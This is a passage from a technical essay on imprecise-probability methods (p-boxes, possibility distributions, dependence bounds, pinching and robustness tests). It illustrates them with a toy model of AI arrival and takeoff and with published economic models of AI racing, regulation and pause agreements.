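Running one simulation inside another also takes a lot of computation. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* to check their own method on a model of a structure in an earthquake. The only imprecise input was the main frequency of the shaking. They tried 201 values of it with 10,000 random draws for each, or about 2 million runs. Trying 201 values of a second imprecise input as well would have raised the total to about 400 million.

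The hybrid algorithm would need only two runs per draw for the invented model, one at each end of the range. But in general, step 3 requires a search, which becomes slower with more imprecise inputs or a less linear model. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes training a neural network to predict the output interval directly. This reduces the number of model runs, but a prediction error could make the interval too narrow.

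### P-box arithmetic

A modeller whose imprecise inputs are p-boxes can cut each box into slices of known weight. A slice gives the range in which some part of the distribution must lie, such as the shortest fifth of all takeoffs. The p-box that follows from the takeoff judgment has four slices:

| Part of the distribution | Weight | Possible durations |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest takeoffs | 0.2 | 0.1 to 2 years |
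| Next shortest | 0.3 | 0.5 to 2 years |
| Next longest | 0.3 | 1 to 4 years |
| Longest takeoffs | 0.2 | 1 to 10 years |

She then combines every slice of one input with every slice of the others. Each combination is a box of possible input values, and she finds the smallest and largest outputs the model gives for values in that box. If the inputs are independent, the weight of a box is the product of the weights of its slices. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the method to models that also have precise inputs, which the modeller draws at random as in the hybrid algorithm.

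For the invented model, p-box arithmetic again gives 0.31 to 0.65. For example, when AI arrives in 3 years, a takeoff ends too early if it lasts less than 3 years. The two shorter slices lie entirely below 3 years and the two longer ones partly, so the belief is 0.5 and the plausibility is 1, as in the second row of the hybrid table. The results match because the bad event depends only on whether the duration is below some limit. For a range with two ends, such as a takeoff lasting 1 to 2 years, the slices may give wider bounds, because the p-box is looser than the judgment it came from.

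The number of boxes multiplies with each input, so six imprecise inputs with ten slices each make a million boxes, and each box needs its own minimum and maximum. Using fewer slices saves time but gives wider bounds, as *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) explains for the risk of collisions in orbit. The error is conservative, because the wider bounds still contain the finer ones.

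### Faster methods and their limits

Kreinovich and colleagues propose handling each kind of uncertainty separately. They approximate the model as linear around the best estimates of its inputs, so that the error in the output is a weighted sum of the errors in the inputs. The modeller can then split this sum into random, interval and fuzzy parts, estimate each by its own method, and combine them at the end if necessary.

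For the random part, about 25 runs of the model give the standard deviation to within roughly 20%, even with thousands of inputs. For the interval part, the modeller draws errors from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy errors is also Cauchy, and its width parameter equals the largest error that the intervals allow. The modeller uses the distribution only to find the width of an interval and does not have to believe that the errors follow it.

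The straight-line approximation works well when errors are small, because the terms it leaves out are much smaller. For example, the square of a 10% error is 1%. The sum T + D is exactly linear, but a takeoff model in which AI research speeds up further AI research is not, and a straight line could be badly wrong when takeoff duration ranges from 0.1 to 10 years.

For more accurate answers, Kreinovich and colleagues suggest searching for the extremes by gradient descent, which moves step by step in whichever direction changes the output most. They accept that the search may stop at a local extreme. This is reasonable because finding the exact range is NP-hard even for quadratic models, so no known fast method always works. But a search that stops short of the true extreme makes the interval too narrow, and the modeller may be unable to tell.

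Luo and colleagues avoid the double loop in another way. They assign a temporary distribution to the imprecise inputs θ, calculate the joint distribution of θ and the output x, and then divide the temporary distribution out again:

f(x given θ) = f(x and θ) / f(θ)

This gives an output distribution for each value of θ, and the bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities among them. In the earthquake example, 2,000 runs gave results close to those of the 2 million, though less accurate than in a simpler test. In a simulated crash with two imprecise inputs, the mass and speed of the object that hits the structure, two full loops would have taken too much computation even for the comparison, so Luo and colleagues checked 200 runs of their method against simulations at the ends of the two ranges. This was reasonable because a heavier or faster object generally passes on more energy.

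The paper reports that its method works efficiently with one or two imprecise inputs but becomes difficult with more, and that it needs refinement for rare events. Both limits matter for AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, and some of the outcomes people most want to forecast may be rare. But a forecasting model made of a few equations runs far faster than a car-crash simulation, so a modeller with only two or three imprecise inputs could often run the two loops in a practical amount of time.

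Established practice is an obstacle as well as computing time. Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods are still the most common in risk management and that organisations make limited use of the alternatives. They left p-boxes and imprecise probability out of their main classification because these fit poorly with the methods common in day-to-day risk work.

### When arrival and takeoff are related

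All the results for the invented model so far assume that arrival and takeoff are independent. When we multiplied 0.2 by 0.5 in the first cell, we assumed that the forecaster's confidence in the takeoff range of 1 to 2 years is the same whether AI arrives in 1 year or in 12. If she doesn't know how arrival and takeoff are related, the multiplication isn't justified.

The Fréchet bounds show what she can say without any assumption about dependence. For events A and B with probabilities p and q,

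max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

The first line is the rule that gave 0.3 to 0.6 for two events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and the same idea applies to whole distributions. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution, and different copulas represent different kinds of dependence. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) concludes that a modeller with two p-boxes and no information about how the quantities interact should use the widest possible pair of copulas, which correspond to the lower and upper Fréchet bounds for "A and B".

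Iskandar shows how to do this for a complete model. The boxes and the total weight of each input slice stay fixed, but the weights of individual boxes can vary. The modeller looks for the weights that minimise the lower bound, then for those that maximise the upper bound. Both searches are linear programming problems, which computers solve routinely.

The invented model is small enough to do this by hand. The weights in each row of the twelve-cell table must still add up to the probability of that arrival date, and those in each column to the weight of that range. To make the belief as low as possible, we can pair the dates and ranges like this:

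| Arrival | Takeoff duration | Weight | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 to 10 years | 0.2 | 1.1 to 11 years from now |
| 3 years | 0.5 to 4 years | 0.3 | 3.5 to 7 years from now |
| 5 years | 1 to 2 years | 0.3 | 6 to 7 years from now |
| 12 years | 1 to 2 years | 0.2 | 13 to 14 years from now |

None of these intervals lies entirely below 6 years, so the belief falls from 0.31 to 0. We get the highest plausibility by pairing arrival in 5 years with the two wider ranges, which allow a takeoff of under a year. This raises the plausibility from 0.65 to 0.80.

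The interval is now 0 to 0.80, the same as if the forecaster knew only that takeoff would last between 0.1 and 10 years. Her more detailed judgment about duration narrows the bounds on this risk only if she can also say something about how duration depends on the arrival date. The lower bound comes from a plausible arrangement in which takeoff is faster the later it starts, as it might be if computing power kept growing.

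In Iskandar's illustrative decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence also gave a narrower range of outcomes. Assuming independence can also make the range too wide, because it gives weight to combinations of inputs that cannot occur together. If a modeller has evidence for a particular kind of dependence, she can choose a copula that represents it and get narrower bounds than Fréchet's. But a copula chosen without evidence is as arbitrary as a uniform distribution on a range.

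### One level or several

Step 2 of the hybrid algorithm cuts all the possibilistic inputs at the same level, which involves a further, implicit assumption. This made no difference to the invented model, which had only one such input. Now suppose that two laboratories each go through a takeoff, and that a takeoff of under one year has possibility 0.5 for each. The possibility that at least one takeoff is this fast should be an upper limit on the probability that at least one is.

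With a shared level, both cuts include durations of under one year if the level is below 0.5, and neither does if it is above. At least one takeoff of under a year is therefore possible in half of the rounds, which gives a plausibility of 0.5. But each event could have a probability of 0.5, and if the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The supposed upper limit is too low. Baudrit and colleagues proposed the independent random set method, which changes only step 2, where the modeller now draws a separate level for each possibilistic input. It gives 0.75 here. Dubois and Guyonnet report that Couso and colleagues had already shown that the method's bounds are a cautious counterpart of an ordinary simulation with independent inputs.

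Separate levels are not always the safer choice. If a disaster would occur only when both takeoffs last under a year, separate levels give it a plausibility of 0.25, but its probability could be 0.5 if the same technical breakthrough made both takeoffs that short.

| Event | Shared level | Separate levels | Fréchet upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one takeoff of under a year | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
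| Both takeoffs under a year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Dubois and Guyonnet interpret the choice between shared and separate levels as an assumption about whether the sources of information depend on each other. A shared level treats them as completely dependent, which makes some sense if one expert supplied all the ranges and a single mistake would affect them all. Separate levels suit experts who worked independently. Dubois and Guyonnet add that the two methods gave very similar results in a 2007 comparison. This suggests that the choice matters little for similar models, but the laboratories show that the gap can be large when any one of several events would be enough to cause harm.

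A modeller who prefers to keep possibility distributions can also correct the shared-level result. Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke (2011), in *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures*, cite a rule from earlier work by Destercke and colleagues, which replaces a joint degree of possibility π for n independent inputs with

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

For the two laboratories, this raises 0.5 to 0.75. The correction grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a forecaster identifies ten ways a takeoff could go badly wrong, each with possibility 0.05. A shared level gives a possibility of 0.05 that at least one of them happens, however many more dangers of the same kind she adds. If the ten are independent, the upper limit on the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, and if she knows nothing about how they are related, it is 0.50.

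## Does a risk conclusion hold whichever inputs are treated as probabilistic?

Before running the hybrid algorithm, a modeller has to decide which inputs to treat as precise and which as imprecise. Two analysts could share a model and still choose differently, because one accepts a distribution for arrival dates that the other considers guesswork. If their results fall on opposite sides of an important risk threshold, the conclusion depends on which inputs were treated as precise.

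A robustness test checks for this:

1. State the conclusion with a threshold, such as "the risk is above 10%".
2. List the treatments that someone could reasonably defend.
3. Compute the interval of risk under each treatment. A single probability counts as an interval of zero width.
4. Call the conclusion robust only if every interval lies entirely on the same side of the threshold.

The modeller should fix the threshold first. Otherwise she could look at the intervals and pick a threshold that they all happen to clear.

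Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, apply the same rule to the bounds from a single analysis. If the upper bound is below the level of concern, no further study is necessary. If the lower bound is above it, the decision is also clear. They find such clear results "surprisingly common", even when the inputs are very uncertain.

Risk analysts have often run several methods on the same problem. *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation* (Baudrit and Dubois, 2005) compares four methods on a risk assessment. *Joint propagation of variability and imprecision* compares joint methods with interval analysis and ordinary simulation for polluted groundwater. *Hierarchical propagation of probabilistic and non-probabilistic uncertainty* reports that, for a flood dike, a hybrid method gave more cautious risk estimates than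 a purely probabilistic two-loop simulation. The robustness test is whether such differences are large enough to change a stated conclusion.

### Four treatments of arrival and takeoff

The invented model of arrival and takeoff has two inputs, and each can be treated as probabilistic or not, so there are four treatments. The bad event is that takeoff ends before researchers finish 6 years of safety work, and the conclusion to test is that the probability of this event is above 10%.

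Each input needs a precise and an imprecise version. For arrival, the precise version assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to 1, 3, 5 and 12 years. The imprecise version is the tight possibility distribution that covers that distribution, with a weight of 0.6 on "3 or 5 years" and 0.4 on "any of the four dates".

The imprecise version of takeoff is the forecaster's judgment, which puts a weight of 0.5 on 1 to 2 years, 0.3 on 0.5 to 4 years and 0.2 on 0.1 to 10 years. For the precise version, the modeller spreads each weight evenly over its range. This adds information that the forecaster did not give, and the test shows how much the added information matters.

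If both inputs have precise probabilities, we need the chances that takeoff lasts less than 5, 3 and 1 years, the limits for arrival in 1, 3 and 5 years respectively.

P(D < 5) = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 4.9/9.9 = 0.899

P(D < 3) = 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.5/3.5 + 0.2 × 2.9/9.9 = 0.773

P(D < 1) = 0.3 × 0.5/3.5 + 0.2 × 0.9/9.9 = 0.061

An arrival in 12 years is always safe, so

P(bad) = 0.2 × 0.899 + 0.3 × 0.773 + 0.3 × 0.061 = 0.43

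If takeoff is imprecise and arrival precise, the interval is 0.31 to 0.65, as before.

If arrival is imprecise and takeoff precise, the lower bound comes from the latest date in each focal set and the upper bound from the earliest. The latest dates are 5 and 12 years, and the earliest are 3 years and 1 year:

lower P(bad) = 0.6 × 0.061 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.04

upper P(bad) = 0.6 × 0.773 + 0.4 × 0.899 = 0.82

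With both inputs imprecise, the interval is 0 to 1, so two fairly informative judgments give no information about the risk. This happens because the forecaster's judgments allow AI to arrive in exactly 5 years and takeoff to last exactly 18 months, in which case the bad event cannot happen. They also allow arrival in exactly 3 years with the same takeoff, in which case it certainly happens.

The table also shows the results if the safety work takes 20 years.

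| Treatment | Risk if safety work takes 6 years | Risk if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs precise | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Takeoff imprecise | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Arrival imprecise | 0.04 to 0.82 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Both inputs imprecise | 0 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

For 6 years of work, the conclusion that the risk is above 10% holds without a probability distribution for takeoff, as long as the analyst is confident in the arrival distribution. If she isn't, she can't keep the conclusion, however carefully she has modelled takeoff.

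The conclusion "below 90%" holds when both inputs are precise. It also holds when the modeller makes only one of them imprecise, because the upper bounds in those two cases are 0.65 and 0.82, but it fails when she makes both imprecise. Many sensitivity studies change one input at a time, and such a study would not have revealed this failure.

If the work takes 20 years, "above 10%" and "above 90%" are both robust. Takeoff can end after the work is finished only if AI arrives in 12 years and takeoff then lasts at least 8. The only pair of focal sets that allows this is "any of the four dates" with "0.1 to 10 years", which has a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The lower bound is therefore 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

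In Ferson and Tucker's report, the estimated risk that waves will overcome the stone facing of a dike depends heavily on how the inputs are treated. For four of the six inputs, such as the thickness of the blocks, they had only ranges. For the other two, the height and steepness of the waves, they knew the shape of the distribution but had only ranges for its parameters. When they replaced the ranges with uniform distributions and the uncertain parameters with their midpoints, 10 million simulated draws gave a risk of 0.0000141. When they kept the ranges, the bounds on the risk were 0 and 0.044. Without an assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, the upper bound rose to about 0.24.

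The upper bound of 0.044 is about 3,100 times the simulated risk. (The report says "over 3,600 times", which does not match its own figures.) A two-loop simulation also stayed below the upper bound, with a highest risk of 0.008 across its 10,000 outer rounds, because it drew the uncertain values from uniform distributions. The conclusion that the dike's risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore depends entirely on treating the ranges as probabilities. The weaker conclusion that the risk is below 5% holds without that treatment, but still assumes independence.

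### Why loosening an input can only widen the interval

In both columns of the table, the interval with both inputs imprecise contains all the others. This always happens if the focal sets of different inputs are independent and the modeller can recover each input's precise distribution from its imprecise version by dividing each focal weight among the values in its set. For arrival, she does this by dividing the 0.6 equally between 3 and 5 years and the 0.4 equally between 1 and 12 years.

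Suppose she loosens one input and leaves the others as they are.

1. Take one focal set E of the loosened input and one focal set of each other input. The model's output interval for E includes its outputs for every value in E, so it contains the output interval for each single value.
2. If the interval for E lies entirely in the bad region, the interval for each value in E does too. All the weight that counts towards the belief after loosening therefore also counted before, so loosening can't raise the lower bound.
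3. If the interval for some value in E reaches the bad region, the interval for E reaches it too. All the weight that counted towards the plausibility before therefore still counts, so loosening can't reduce the upper bound.
4. The inputs are independent, so dividing the weight of E among its values does not change the total weight that E has in combination with the other inputs. Steps 2 and 3 therefore still hold after adding up all the combinations.

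The modeller can start with any choice of probabilistic inputs and make those inputs imprecise one by one. Each change widens the resulting interval or leaves it the same, so the final interval contains the first. A conclusion that holds when every input is imprecise therefore holds whichever inputs are treated as probabilistic. Ferson and Tucker similarly point out that when a modeller replaces an imprecise input with a precise one, the new result lies within the original bounds, whichever distribution the modeller chooses.

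One run with every input treated as imprecise is enough to tell whether a conclusion holds whichever inputs are treated as probabilistic. Checking each combination of probabilistic and imprecise inputs separately would take 2³³ runs, or about 8.6 billion, for a model with 33 uncertain parameters like the AI Futures Project's.

When that run fails, the other treatments are still useful because they show which input the conclusion depends on. Some of them may also be the only ones worth considering. A modeller with a long record of data for one input has no reason to include treatments that ignore that record. In the invented model, good evidence for the arrival distribution would leave only the treatments with results of 0.43 and 0.31 to 0.65, so "above 10%" would be robust.

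The widening result fails if the imprecise version does not cover the precise one. Suppose a modeller replaces the precise takeoff distribution with only the range she is most confident in, 1 to 2 years. With precise arrival dates and 6 years of work, takeoff then ends too early if arrival comes in 1 or 3 years, but not otherwise. The risk interval shrinks to a single point, 0.50, and misses the precise answer of 0.43. Modellers can easily make this mistake, because "a plausible range" often means one that leaves out the tails.

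A conclusion that holds under one treatment can also fail under another if the two make different assumptions about dependence. In the earlier example of two laboratories, cutting both takeoffs at a shared level gave an upper bound of 0.5 on the chance of at least one fast takeoff, although two precise, independent takeoffs could give 0.75. The conclusion that this chance is below 60% would hold with both inputs imprecise and fail with both precise. A modeller who wants to rely on a single run should therefore draw a separate level for each input, and must also find the true extremes of the output.

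### Pinching

When a conclusion fails, the modeller may want to know which input to study further. Ferson and Tucker recommend "pinching", which means replacing an imprecise input with a more precise one and measuring how much the uncertainty shrinks:

reduction = 1 − (uncertainty after pinching / uncertainty before)

The usual measure of uncertainty is the area between the two curves of a p-box. For the probability of a single event, the measure can be the width of the interval.

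With 6 years of safety work and both inputs imprecise, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Making only arrival precise narrows it to 0.31 to 0.65, which removes 66% of the width. Making only takeoff precise narrows it to 0.04 to 0.82, which removes 21%. Better evidence about arrival dates would therefore narrow the interval more than better evidence about takeoff.

These percentages depend on the distribution that the modeller pinches to. A takeoff of exactly 18 months is compatible with the forecaster's judgment, but pinching to it would remove nothing, because the outcome would still depend on whether AI arrived in 3 years or 5. The most that pinching takeoff could remove is 38%, with a distribution that puts 0.5 of the probability between 1 and 2 years, 0.3 between 3 and 4, and 0.2 above 5. Pinching arrival would remove between 50% and 70%, so arrival ranks first whichever distributions the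 modeller chooses.

A narrower interval may still not show whether the risk exceeds the 10% threshold. New evidence that put arrival at exactly 5 years would halve the interval's width, leaving a range of 0 to 0.5 that still contains the threshold. Evidence that put arrival at exactly 3 years would narrow the interval by the same amount, but the new range, 0.5 to 1, would be entirely above the threshold. A modeller who cares about one threshold should therefore check where the pinched interval lies as well as how wide it is.

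One of the six inputs in the dike study was a factor representing the analysts' doubts about the formula itself. Pinching this factor removed 53% of the uncertainty, compared with 23% for wave height and 10% for block thickness, which made it a good target for research. The order was the same for every pinching Ferson and Tucker tried. However, the factor was a poor target for engineering, because changing it would have altered the dike's calculated reliability relatively little.

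### Pinching and variance

Most sensitivity analysis measures uncertainty by variance. The modeller gives every input a probability distribution and calculates how much of the output's variance each input accounts for:

share of X = variance of E(output given X) / variance of the output

This share is known as a first-order Sobol' index. In the invented model, the output is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. With both inputs precise and 6 years of work, the output's variance is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245. Arrival accounts for 64% of that variance and takeoff for 15%. The remaining 21% arises because the effect of takeoff duration depends on the arrival date.

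Arrival ranks first by both methods here. The variance shares measure the effect of learning the actual arrival date, assuming the distributions are right, whereas pinching measures the effect of having good grounds for a distribution in the first place.

Analyses based on imprecision and on variance can disagree sharply about how much each input matters. Ferson and Tucker add two quantities, A and B. A has a uniform distribution whose lower end is between 4 and 5 and whose upper end is between 5 and 6. B has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean between 8 and 9. Replacing either with a precise distribution removes about 47% of the area between the bounds on their sum. But a uniform distribution from 4.5 to 5.5 has a variance of only 0.083, so a variance analysis would attribute 8% of the sum's variance to A and 92% to B. The results differ because B varies much more than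 A, while the analyst knows about as little about one distribution as the other.

Reductions from pinching also need not add up to 100%. In another of Ferson and Tucker's examples, an analyst multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 2, so the product lies between 0 and 8. Fixing any one of them at its midpoint, 1, halves that range. Each quantity therefore accounts for 50% of the uncertainty, and the three reductions add up to 150%. Ferson and Tucker call the belief that uncertainty must divide up like variance the "anova myth", after a statistical method for dividing up variance. They were responding to the claim that a model can have at most ten influential inputs because no more than ten can each account for a tenth of the total. If the product had a hundred such quantities, each would still account for half of the range.

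*Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities* (2017) extends Sobol' indices to inputs that are p-boxes, and notes that few publications had dealt with sensitivity analysis for imprecise inputs.

Models of AI risk have so far followed the probabilistic approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts estimated these four inputs, with confidence intervals, for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts did so for all nine. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a simulation.

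To find which factors contribute most to the uncertainty, they use an index that measures how far the whole distribution of risk moves when one factor is known. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty. They also divide the increase in risk caused by AI among the four factors, using shares scaled to total 100%. Both calculations start from the fitted distributions, so neither can measure how much the results depend on the fitting.

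That dependence may matter. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI systems then available than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would sometimes hinder an attacker, and to their intervals, which were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's and so lowered the average. The conclusion that AI lowers the risk in these scenarios therefore depends partly on the shape of the distributions. A modeller could test it by using the experts' confidence intervals directly as focal sets. Treating each of the four factors as either probabilistic or imprecise would give 16 combinations. If the focal sets were independent, the bounds from the combination with every factor imprecise would contain the results of the others.

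### Assumptions that the treatments share

All four treatments of the invented model take the length of the safety work as given, although nobody would know it exactly and the result is very sensitive to it. When arrival and takeoff are both imprecise, the lower bound on the risk is 0 if the work takes 7 years or less. It jumps to 0.30 if the work takes longer, because a takeoff of 1 to 2 years that starts in 3 or 5 years is certain to end within 7 years. The conclusion that the risk is above 10% is therefore robust only if the work is certain to take more than 7 years.

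The model also assumes that a takeoff that ends too early always counts as the bad event. Suppose we are interested in catastrophes, and unfinished safety work leads to one with a probability q that could be anything from 0.05 to 0.9. Even with 20 years of work, the lower bound on the risk of catastrophe is then

0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046

and "above 10%" is no longer robust. It would hold only if q were above about 0.11. None of the original four treatments could have revealed this, because none of them included q. A conclusion can be robust to every choice about the inputs of a model and still depend on an input that the modeller left out.

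Another shared assumption is that arrival date and takeoff duration are independent. With 6 years of work, precise arrival dates and imprecise takeoff, dropping this assumption widened the interval to 0 to 0.80. So when takeoff duration is imprecise, the conclusion "above 10%" holds only if we know how duration depends on the arrival date. If both inputs are precise, dropping independence gives 0.27 to 0.56, and the conclusion holds. With 20 years of work and both inputs imprecise, dropping independence reduces the lower bound from 0.92 to 0.80, so "above 10%" still holds but "above 90%" does not.

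Ferson and Tucker also pinch dependence. For the sum of A and B, assuming independence rather than nothing about dependence reduced the uncertainty by 30.5%. In the invented model with imprecise takeoff, the same assumption reduces the width by more than half, from 0.80 to 0.34. Evidence about whether later takeoffs would be faster could therefore be about as valuable as evidence about takeoff duration.

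The risk conclusion depends as much on the ranges as on the structure. The table below shows the lower bound on the risk when both inputs are imprecise and the work takes 20 years.

| What the forecaster knows about takeoff duration | Lower bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| The full judgment, with three nested ranges | 0.92 |
| Only that it will last 0.1 to 10 years | 0.60 |
| Only that it will last 0.1 to 30 years | 0 |

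The upper bound is 1 in every row, so with the last range the interval is 0 to 1 and no conclusion about the risk holds. Making arrival imprecise involves a similar choice, between a tight and a looser conversion of the arrival distribution. The test used the tight one. The looser one, which suits personal judgments better, would reduce the 0.92 to 0.84.

People with a stake in a conclusion can make it fail the robustness test by widening an input's range, or help it pass by choosing narrow ranges. Ferson and Tucker list "susceptibility to gaming" among the known pitfalls of pinching when several interests are involved, and the robustness test shares this weakness. Analysts can limit it by agreeing on the ranges before anyone runs the model, or by reporting how much wider a range would have to be before the conclusion failed.

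That report would be reassuring for the 20-year case. If a critic thinks takeoff might take centuries or never finish, and replaces the widest range with one that has no upper limit, the lower bound falls only to 0.80, because that range carries 0.2 of the weight. AI arrives within 12 years in this model, so any takeoff of at most 4 years ends within 16. The conclusion "above 10%" therefore holds for anyone who is more than 10% sure that takeoff will last at most 4 years. A critic who accepts the rest of the model would have to dispute that one judgment, which is much easier to argue about than an entire distribution.

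A forecaster may be unable to state any range, which Kutej and Rass call ignorance. They point out that many methods assume people can formally express at least part of what they know. The robustness test also makes this assumption. Giving an unknown input the widest conceivable range allows the calculation to run, but the resulting probability range will often be 0 to 1. The conclusions "above 10%" and "below 10%" then both fail the test, so a failure is not evidence that the opposite conclusion is true.

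## What do published AI takeoff and timeline estimates support once their precision is relaxed?

No published forecast of AI timelines or takeoff appears to use a p-box, a credal set or a possibility distribution. But several give ranges for their inputs, so a reader can relax the precision and see which conclusions still hold.

The closest design is the model of regulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which assigns no distribution to one unknown, the productivity of safety research. A regulator's promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity she cannot rule out.

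### A guarantee without a distribution

Takeoff in Gan's model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of leading to an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan warns that they describe a scenario and are not estimates.

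The regulator wants to promise that the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur, will stay below 0.049 a month and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late. Safety research lowers the hazard, but nobody has measured its productivity, meaning how much protection a month of research provides. Gan therefore fits a reference value for productivity to another AI Futures Project judgment, that a system of safety rules would cut the 75% to about 40%.

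Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which is about 57 times the ceiling. The research has to reduce the hazard by that factor, and Gan measures the amount needed by its logarithm:

ln(57) ≈ 4.05

At the reference productivity, a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety would gain at most 0.236 a month on this scale, so it would need 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months in total. Both promises are therefore possible only if productivity is at least

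17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the reference value. No rule can do better, because this calculation already assumes that the laboratory does nothing but safety research.

Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises at any productivity above 0.69. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed path 12 months late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. It is not known whether some other policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

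The regulator needs only the lower end of a range for this analysis. If she is confident that productivity is at least 0.7, she can make both promises without deciding whether 0.8 is more likely than 1.2. The other inputs are still precise, however, and they affect the answer. The required productivity does not change when Gan repeats the analysis with full-speed catastrophe probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%, but this is because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the hazard each time. If the probability were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.049, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling, and the minimum productivity would be 0.35 instead of 0.57.

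### Takeoffs of 9 to 36 months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff model to study why competing laboratories move so fast. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each is more likely to win it by arriving earlier. Each puts half its computing power into capability research. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

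Gan tries several full-speed takeoff lengths. The results below keep the strength of the competition fixed.

| Full-speed takeoff | Catastrophe probability if laboratories race | Under a common limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |

In a separate check, Gan keeps takeoff at 18 months and lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, which the common limit then reduces to 3.8%. So a common limit would greatly reduce the risk in this case and in every row of the table. But all these cases assume that safety research works. If it produced no protection, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calculations even a common limit would not slow the laboratories down.

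The estimate of how much the prize contributes is much less stable. Removing the competition for it first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. But each laboratory also ignores two thirds of the danger it creates, because that part falls on its rivals. If we first make laboratories take that danger into account, removing the competition closes only 39% of the gap. The two estimates average 65%, but this average falls to 44% when the catastrophe probability is 25%. The conclusion that the prize explains most of the gap is therefore not robust, even with takeoff fixed at 18 months.

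The range of 9 to 36 months that Gan tried is also narrower than it looks. Gan quotes the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecasts for the same stretch of development, which have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Each forecast therefore gives at least a 10% chance of a takeoff longer than 36 months. On Bostrom's scale, which Sarma and colleagues quote, a takeoff of months to years is "moderate", so the range excludes both fast takeoffs of days and slow takeoffs of decades.

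Gan varies the takeoff length with the catastrophe probability held at 75%, and the probability with the length held at 18 months, but never both. We can check one missing combination from the published figures. If there were no prize for arriving early, a laboratory that uses half its computing power for capability research would slow down if an extra month of delay reduced the total hazard by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is above zero because the laboratory is impatient and bears only a third of the hazard it causes. The table shows how much a month of delay would reduce the total hazard.

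| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 18-month takeoff | 9-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 15% | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Gan gives the figures for a 75% probability, and those for 15% follow because the benefit of delay is proportional to the total hazard. Three of the four figures are above 0.75. In those cases the laboratory would slow down if there were no prize, so competition is needed to explain why it doesn't slow down. With a 9-month takeoff and a 15% probability, it would speed up even without a prize. This result appears only when takeoff is shorter and the probability is also lower.

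A third model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), applies the takeoff framework to two countries that agree to pause. In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a country would need to reach the frontier by secretly resuming development falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth the cost.

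In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the cost is known only to within a factor of two, the agreement could last anywhere from 0 to 31.8 months. If the other inputs are right, it would not last the five years that one AI Futures Project proposal calls for. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5, so a conclusion about five years should also consider the combined effect of cheaper monitoring and safety research.

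### Does AI research speed itself up enough?

Gan's models assume that takeoff will happen. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, whether it happens depends on a number, r, that measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress in the model accelerates without limit if r is above 1, with each improvement making the next one come sooner, but not if r is 1 or less.

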